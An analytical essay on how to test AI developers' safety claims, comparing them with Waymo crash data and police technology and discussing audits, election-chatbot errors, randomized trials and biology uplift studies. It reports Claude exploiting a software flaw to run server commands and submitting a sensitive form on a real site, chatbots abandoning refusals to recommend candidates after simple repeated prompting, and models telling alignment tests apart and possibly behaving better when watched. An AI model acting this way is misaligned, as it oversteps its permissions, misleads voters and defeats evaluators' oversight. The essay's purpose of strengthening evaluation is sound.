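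The second half, that misuse was rare, is based on a rate measured in real use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of them. That is at most about five conversations, and with so small a count, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the reported rate to more than double it. The rate also looks smaller because it is a share of all conversations, when only 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting. Roughly one in 250 of those election conversations broke the rules. That is still rare, but the number of rule-breaking requests is only a proxy for harm, because Claude may have refused them or may have helped someone do real damage.

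Developers also judge the severity of their own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It deserves credit for disclosing them, and it notified the government agencies whose websites were involved. But it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so readers can't ask them whether they agree with that assessment.

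The most ambitious claim is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo, the robotaxi company, makes one before it releases a new version of its driving system. Its engineers list the hazards, set a standard for each and gather evidence that the system meets it. Waymo then uses its crash record to check whether the argument was right.

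### How Waymo arrives at 82%

Waymo's crash record is the closest match to a police vendor's harm-reduction claim. Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77.

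Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They calculated the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile, but they could not adjust for the time of day.

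The comparison group is every human driver in those places, including drunk and exhausted ones. That group is right for estimating what happens when a Waymo replaces an average car, but it can't show whether a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says public data don't record how many miles such people drive. It also lacks public data on a wide range of outcomes for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. A narrower comparison is still possible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that researchers have compared crash rates among Waymo, Uber and other services within San Francisco.

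Waymo's researchers adjusted the human crash rate upward, which favours Waymo, because a federal estimate says drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) instead of 3.77. Some adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every injury crash, but the right figure for these cities may differ from the national one.

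Waymo's cars also often travel empty, when a crash can injure only people outside the car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports on driverless crashes from several companies. Among the more serious crashes, 28% caused an injury, but the figure was 44% when someone was in the driverless car. If every Waymo had carried a passenger, its injury crashes might have been about 1.56 times as frequent. This is a rough correction, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

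| Calculation | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| No adjustment for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% fewer |
| As if every Waymo carried a passenger | 1.04 | 3.77 | 72% fewer |
| Both changes | 1.04 | 2.56 | 59% fewer |

The reduction is large even in the least favourable row. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. This figure supports the finding because an airbag fires whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's researchers did not adjust for unreported cases.

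Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes is less certain because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo counts a crash as causing serious injury only after obtaining the police report, and lists it as unknown until then. A few unknown cases could noticeably change the percentage but couldn't erase the difference. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. The 82% figure doesn't show whether deaths fell, and it doesn't cover freeways.

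### What outsiders found when they recounted

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. With only 64 crashes to go on, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports from a longer period.

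The results varied by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own page reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but someone who had read only Waymo's would probably expect police-reportable crashes to have fallen by more than 35%.

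Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, and 90% fewer than among drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The second comparison largely answers the objection that Waymo is comparing new cars with old ones. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent evidence.

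Outsiders could make these checks because a federal order requires companies to report driverless crashes, and because Waymo lets anyone download its mileage and a list matching each crash it counts to the federal report. SoundThinking, by contrast, counts a ShotSpotter error only if a customer complains. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash reports can't be used to compare risks without mileage, because a company with more cars on the road will have more crashes to report. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. If companies publish mileage only when the results flatter them, the public record will make driverless cars look safer than they are.

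The outside studies still depend on Waymo for mileage figures and crash descriptions. If Waymo overstated its mileage, every crash rate would be too low, although it would have to claim more than five times the true distance to erase the difference in injury crashes. The companies write the descriptions in the federal reports. Jang found that the description didn't mention the police in 237 of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency. A researcher who read only the descriptions would mistake some serious crashes for minor ones.

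### Who tests chatbots, and on what terms

Nobody outside the AI companies can count harms per million chatbot conversations, because only the companies have the conversations. Outside evaluators instead test the models, usually for dangerous abilities or for tendencies such as deceiving the user. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this work at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, who can send a model questions and read the answers. A few got access to a model before its release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had begun to receive more, such as a model's written reasoning and the company's internal documents.

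Developers and evaluators typically agree the terms of a test in confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. The non-profit METR was unusually open about this in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). METR had access to the model for about four weeks before release and could see its reasoning. In return for sensitive information, METR gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff the right to review and approve the report, which it said it had not done for any of its other published reports. The conclusion may well have been METR's honest view, but readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher one.

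Payment is another source of dependence. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Government institutes don't need developers' money either, but at the time of the survey they too relied on developers to take part voluntarily. Evaluators who expect to need access to a developer's next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

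Readers often can't find out what the evaluators did. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, or leave out how they ran the tests. Developers also update their systems frequently without asking the evaluators to test them again, so a test result may describe a version that customers no longer use.

In 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Both companies had the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. But each knew that its own models were being tested at the same time, which may have encouraged restraint.

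### Audits that look beyond the model

Brundage and colleagues propose going further, with audits of whole companies. Auditors would see confidential information, interview staff, check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would look at how the company uses its models internally and protects them from theft, which a test of a released chatbot can't cover. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

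- At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and consider risks across the company.
- Levels 3 and 4 would relax the remaining assumptions, until at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

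The proposal recommends level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2 soon for the most advanced. It counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against the company. METR read the argument and the evidence, then published its own judgement. It agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. This kind of review is more demanding than running a benchmark, because the reviewer can look for hazards the developer missed.

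Under the proposal by Brundage and his colleagues, private auditors would do most of the auditing and governments would set the standards. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. But an auditor who depends on a client for income may avoid upsetting it, as happened before the collapse of the energy company Enron. The proposal would therefore make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and create a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and his colleagues don't settle who should pay for audits, and only urge exploring alternatives to payment by the company under audit.

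Many of the proposal's 40-odd contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, certify products or insure AI companies, and these organisations could gain work if audits became standard. The argument doesn't depend on the contributors' motives, but a government considering mandatory audits should ask people who wouldn't gain from them whether the benefits would justify the cost.

### What the law requires

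California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It doesn't require an audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider checked its assessment.

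Companies can sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before selling it in Europe. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office can check a company's claims against the full report, but customers and the rest of the public may see only a summary.

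Three proposals in Congress would go beyond California's law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could stop the release of a dangerous model, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies, so the evaluators would not depend on the companies' goodwill. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

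None of them had become law by early December 2026, and their prospects depend on which coalition forms in the new Congress. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible coalition of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI development, and another of members from both parties who want to speed up the use of AI.

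The FTC can examine safety claims under existing consumer protection law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas, which are not findings of wrongdoing, reportedly call for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

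The FTC could apply the substantiation rule, as it did to the scanner company Evolv. For a statement such as "our safeguards pointed people to reliable sources", it would ask what Anthropic had measured by the day it published the post. The rule fits an advertisement better than a technical report, because the FTC has to show that a misleading claim was likely to matter to customers' decisions.

### The dispute over chatbots' election answers

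In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a test of how seven AI products answered voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude had the highest error rate, with mistakes in one in three voting answers, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

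The test had some strengths. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they didn't write questions to trip the chatbots up, and they put the same kinds of question to all seven products. No AI developer commissioned the work. The nonprofit paid Dewey Digital, part of a political consulting firm, whose head said there was much to learn from the work for future AI strategies. The firm may have something to sell to campaigns, but that gives it no evident reason to favour ChatGPT over Claude.

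Anthropic objected to the test conditions. Its spokesperson told NPR that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, a connection meant for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is serious because a company can give Claude extra instructions on its own website, and a test that bypasses them could produce errors that ordinary users never see. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

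Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. The nonprofit's comparison was internal, so readers don't know how many questions it covered or what counted as comparable. Anthropic said that safeguards may have been off, but didn't show that they would have corrected the Michigan deadlines. Its figures on voting advice and misuse measure what people asked for, not whether Claude's answers were right. The objection is also limited because other companies build products on the API, and a voter using one of those could get the same wrong deadline.

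Either side could resolve the dispute with an inexpensive test that puts the same few hundred questions to the website and the API on the same day. Graders who didn't know where each answer came from would then check it against the rules published by election officials. The result would apply only to the version tested. Anthropic had already changed Claude's standing instructions on its website to improve its replies to people who want voting advice, so better answers in a later test wouldn't show that the October result was wrong.

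Refusals also complicate the ranking, because a chatbot that declines to answer makes no factual errors. In the same study, 14% of English voting questions and 32% of Spanish ones produced a refusal, an error message or no answer. A fair comparison would give each product's shares of correct, wrong and missing answers, since a voter who gets a wrong deadline may be less likely to look elsewhere than one who gets no answer.

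*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate test by NPR, which drew a different objection. All five chatbots tested refused at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the user was "in a hurry", every one except Google's Gemini gave a list of candidates to at least some of the invented voters, as Bot Mutiny describes. OpenAI replied that the experiment was deliberately designed to produce that response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

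OpenAI is right that NPR's test can't show how often this happens. Anthropic has better evidence on that question. It estimates that only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations include a request for whom or what to vote for, though the share is about one in 50 among conversations about elections. But NPR was testing whether a refusal holds. Saying you're in a hurry is not a sophisticated attack, so a few prompts of that kind are a fair test of a company's claim that its chatbot doesn't recommend candidates.

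Other tests don't settle how accurate chatbots are about elections. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That figure isn't comparable to the 13.9%, because an answer can be incomplete without being wrong. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers also studying chatbots and elections said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

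Comparing chatbots with what voters would otherwise use would be more useful than measuring another error rate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and it compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a story at all. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". An error rate of 13.9% is too high for voting deadlines, which officials publish, but whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed depends on how often the same people would have found the wrong date on their own.

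## Applying these study designs to AI safety claims

AI developers control which version of a chatbot each user gets and usually keep records of the conversations, so they could test many safety claims much faster than a police vendor. The table matches common claims to designs that could test them.

| Developer's claim | Design | What researchers would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
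| A safeguard reduces harm | Randomised controlled trial across users | Harmful conversations with and without the safeguard | Some users go without it |
| A new version is safer | Staggered release in random order | Groups with the new version and groups still waiting | Other changes during the release |
| Misuse is rare | Audit of logged conversations | A random sample that outsiders label | Logs don't show what users did next |
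| The model gives novices little help with dangerous tasks | Trial of people with and without the model | How many complete the task | Models improve before the trial ends |
| The model behaves safely in tests | New and varied tests | The number of failures | The model may recognise a test |
| Overall risk is low | Outside review of the safety case | The argument and the confidential evidence | Depends on the reviewers' judgement |

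A claim has to be specific before anyone can test it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standard claims that outsiders could clearly verify or disprove. An auditor may therefore first have to get the company to say exactly what it is claiming.

### Turning a safeguard on for some users

Suppose a company says that a new filter halves how often its chatbot helps someone write a scam message. The company could test this by turning the filter on for a random half of its users and counting the scam messages the chatbot helps write in each group.

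Randomly assigning conversations instead of users would cause spillover. A scammer blocked by the filter could keep starting new conversations until he got one without it. Nearly all the scam messages would then come from unfiltered conversations, and the filter would look highly effective even if every scammer eventually got his message. Assigning users reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since one person can open several accounts.

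Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland have already run a trial of this kind on an AI product in ordinary use. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covers 2,379 students and 30 instructors, with access to an AI tutor assigned at random. Across all courses, the tutor lowered final grades by an estimated 0.29 standard deviations, but this is weak evidence of harm because the result was significant only at the 10% level. Grades are still a much better test of a tutor than asking students whether they liked it.

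A company that plans to give everyone the filter could randomly choose the order in which groups of accounts get it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, made a similar comparison without a random order, using data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less, partly because code from AI agents took longer to review. Each firm chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have made other changes at the same time, a risk that a random order would reduce.

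The gap between code written and software produced also has a parallel in safety. A filter could cut the number of scam messages one chatbot writes without reducing fraud, because scammers might switch to another chatbot.

### How many conversations a trial needs

Suppose the chatbot helps with a scam in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the filter would cut this to 1 in 20,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs

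*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations, where *p*₁ is 0.0001 and *p*₂ is 0.00005. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The result is about 470,000 conversations per group, in which the company would expect to find 47 scams without the filter and 24 with it.

The formula treats conversations as independent, but a few users probably account for most scams. If every scammer got help five times, those 47 scams would come from nine or ten people. The trial would then need about five times as many conversations, or 2.35 million per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a 10% reduction, would require about 15 million conversations per group even if they were all independent.

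The developer of a chatbot with ten million conversations a day could assign 5% of its users to each group and collect 2.35 million conversations per group in about five days. Cities have far fewer events to count, so finding out whether gunshot detection saves lives in Chicago could take an estimated 87 years.

### What 1,000 tests without a failure can show

Developers have no customer conversations to count before they release a model, so they rely on tests. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 test requests for help with a scam. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the test doesn't rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, if users made 100,000 such requests a day, the model would fail about 300 times.

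For other numbers of tests, three divided by the number of tests is a good approximation. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will ask. If the 1,000 tests are 50 requests reworded 20 times each, they may be no more informative than 50 tests, and the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. ShotSpotter's live-fire test in Pittsburgh had a similar weakness because its 162 firings came from only nine positions.

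### Labelling conversations

Nobody can read a million conversations, so a company would use a program to flag possible scams. Suppose the program catches every scam but also flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. In 470,000 conversations without the filter, the program would flag 47 scams and 470 harmless conversations. In the same number with the filter, it would flag 24 scams and 470 harmless conversations. The total number of flags would fall by less than 5%, and the company would miss that its filter had halved the number of scams.

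Human reviewers from outside the company can solve this by reading the roughly 1,000 flagged conversations without knowing which of the two groups each came from. They also need to find out how many scams the program misses, which they can do by planting known scam conversations and counting how many it flags. This is a better check than reading unflagged conversations, because even if they read 1,000 and found no scams, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 30 times the rate the company started with.

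Developers already label conversations on a large scale. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, classified more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. The study shows that this is practical, but it isn't an outside check because all three researchers work for OpenAI.

### METR's trials of AI coding tools

How much AI speeds up programming also matters for safety. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, so developers' risk reports include claims about the size of this acceleration.

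*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Manchester's police officers had also overestimated how much time Draft One saved them.

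A trial at Google found the opposite effect to METR's. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tools and tasks differed. METR's programmers worked on code they already knew, which may have left less for AI to add.

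In August 2025, METR began a follow-up study with newer tools and a larger group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the follow-up | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

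METR considers the follow-up results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them. AI saves her 20% of the total time. If she withholds two of those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It published the data, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, found that developers were 5% to 25% faster with AI, depending on the assumptions used.

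A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant used one of two Claude models, assigned at random, to try to make the same program run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The design can show whether a new model adds to the risk, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI.

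Surveying staff is cheaper but much less informative. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's wording and people's difficulty in judging how much AI speeds them up.

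### Do models help novices with dangerous biology?

Developers also make claims about how much their models would help an amateur create a biological weapon. Researchers often call this kind of help "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the effect being measured or its direction.

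*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

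Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This null result is not very informative because so few people in either group succeeded. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rate they observed without AI, they would have needed about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

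The researchers' conclusion that AI did not "substantially increase" completion is therefore too strong. The results for individual steps suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Of the people with AI, 69% learned to keep cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, although chance could explain that gap.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that novices did entirely on a computer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with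 laboratory work. Developers and critics could each cite whichever trial supports their case, so an auditor should ask which tasks an attacker would find hardest.

Neither trial shows how well safeguards work. The laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests. In the computer-based trial, nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information, according to Scale AI. That is a bad sign for the safeguards, but to measure their effect, researchers would need to compare people using the same model with and without safeguards.

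The laboratory trial also wasn't fully independent of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers founded, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, but in a fully independent trial they would also have had no part in the decision to publish.

### Where the comparison with police technology breaks down

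AI models change faster than most police equipment, so the laboratory trial is poor evidence about today's models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis of the trial's transcripts by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. The 2025 models had often given participants wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

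Saved transcripts partly solve this problem. Researchers can put the questions from the transcripts to each new model in days, without recruiting anyone. This measures how good the model's advice is, but not whether a novice could follow it.

Unlike a gunshot sensor, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In November 2026 METR described a study of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 ability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that can do this might behave better in an alignment test than it does with customers. Cotra points out that training may also have taught models to do well on these tests specifically. In either case, the failure rate in use could be much higher than 1,000 tests without a failure would suggest.

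Turning a safeguard on for randomly chosen users avoids this problem, because researchers observe ordinary conversations. Before release, testers could make their tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations. After release, they could compare the failure rate in those tests with the rate in actual use.

The most serious harms are too rare to study in any trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the rate of harm, researchers need about 47 harmful events in the comparison group, however many conversations that takes. That number is tolerable for scam messages but not for attacks that each kill thousands of people.

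For such harms, researchers have to use proxy outcomes, such as whether novices can complete laboratory tasks, and then judge what those outcomes imply about the real risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to make this judgement, and they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. That estimate could help a company decide when to add safeguards, but no trial could check it.

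### Objections about ethics, secrecy and cost

Withholding the scam filter from some users can raise an ethical concern because, if the filter works, those users will get help with about 24 more scams per 470,000 conversations. But the company doesn't know in advance that the filter works, and the filter could do harm of its own by blocking legitimate requests. A staggered release adds no risk if the company would have introduced the filter gradually anyway. The company shouldn't remove a proven safeguard against severe harm just to measure its effect. Trials of dangerous skills need stricter protection, such as the ethics approval and harmless virus that Hong and colleagues used.

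Developers also have reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company has therefore begun giving METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, and METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic is right that some details are dangerous to publish, but withholding them means readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

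METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

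Redaction rights didn't prevent criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Other assessments have needed less secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that its redactions leave out no important information except where noted. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle to a trial of a safeguard, because the company can publish the counts for each group without publishing anyone's conversations.

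The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti, a METR researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). That is about a fifth of what Chicago paid for ShotSpotter each year. It is also similar to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, two of which he puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

Time and staff are bigger obstacles. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do with AI. Each trial could test several models, since most of the costs are fixed. He acknowledges that this works only when a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that anyone can download.

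Large studies are also possible before a model is released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared an unreleased model against internet access on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and the study had 527 usable teams.

### Terms to agree before the test

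An auditor should settle the terms of a test before anyone knows the result, when neither side can tell which choices would favour it. In the scam example, the contract would first define the outcome, perhaps as the number of conversations in which the chatbot writes a message that outside reviewers consider usable for fraud. It might require a reduction of at least 30% for the filter to count as a success. It should also include a second outcome, the number of legitimate requests the filter blocks, because a chatbot that refused every request would otherwise pass the test.

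The contract also has to specify the denominator, because the choice can change a rate greatly, as Anthropic's election figures showed. The auditor should report scams both as a share of all conversations and as a share of requests for that kind of help, and publish the counts behind both rates. Users who stop using the chatbot during the trial should stay in their assigned group.

For the comparison, the two sides should agree on who gets the filter, how to assign it randomly and which version of the model to test. They should also publish the analysis plan in advance. If the company updates the model during the trial, both groups should get the update on the same day.

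The auditor should have enough data access to draw the sample of conversations, including those the filter blocked. A short period of customer-style access isn't enough. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, which allowed it to run five tasks but not to count harm among users. The auditor should also meet the conditions for independence that Anthropic describes, such as holding no shares in the company.

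Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish. METR drafted the summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Chen and Stratton had a better agreement with the company that supplied their data. The company could check the paper for proprietary information but not for its scientific content. An AI developer could have the same right, plus a fixed period to point out errors. The auditor would then publish the result whatever it was, and state where the developer had removed information that affected the conclusions.
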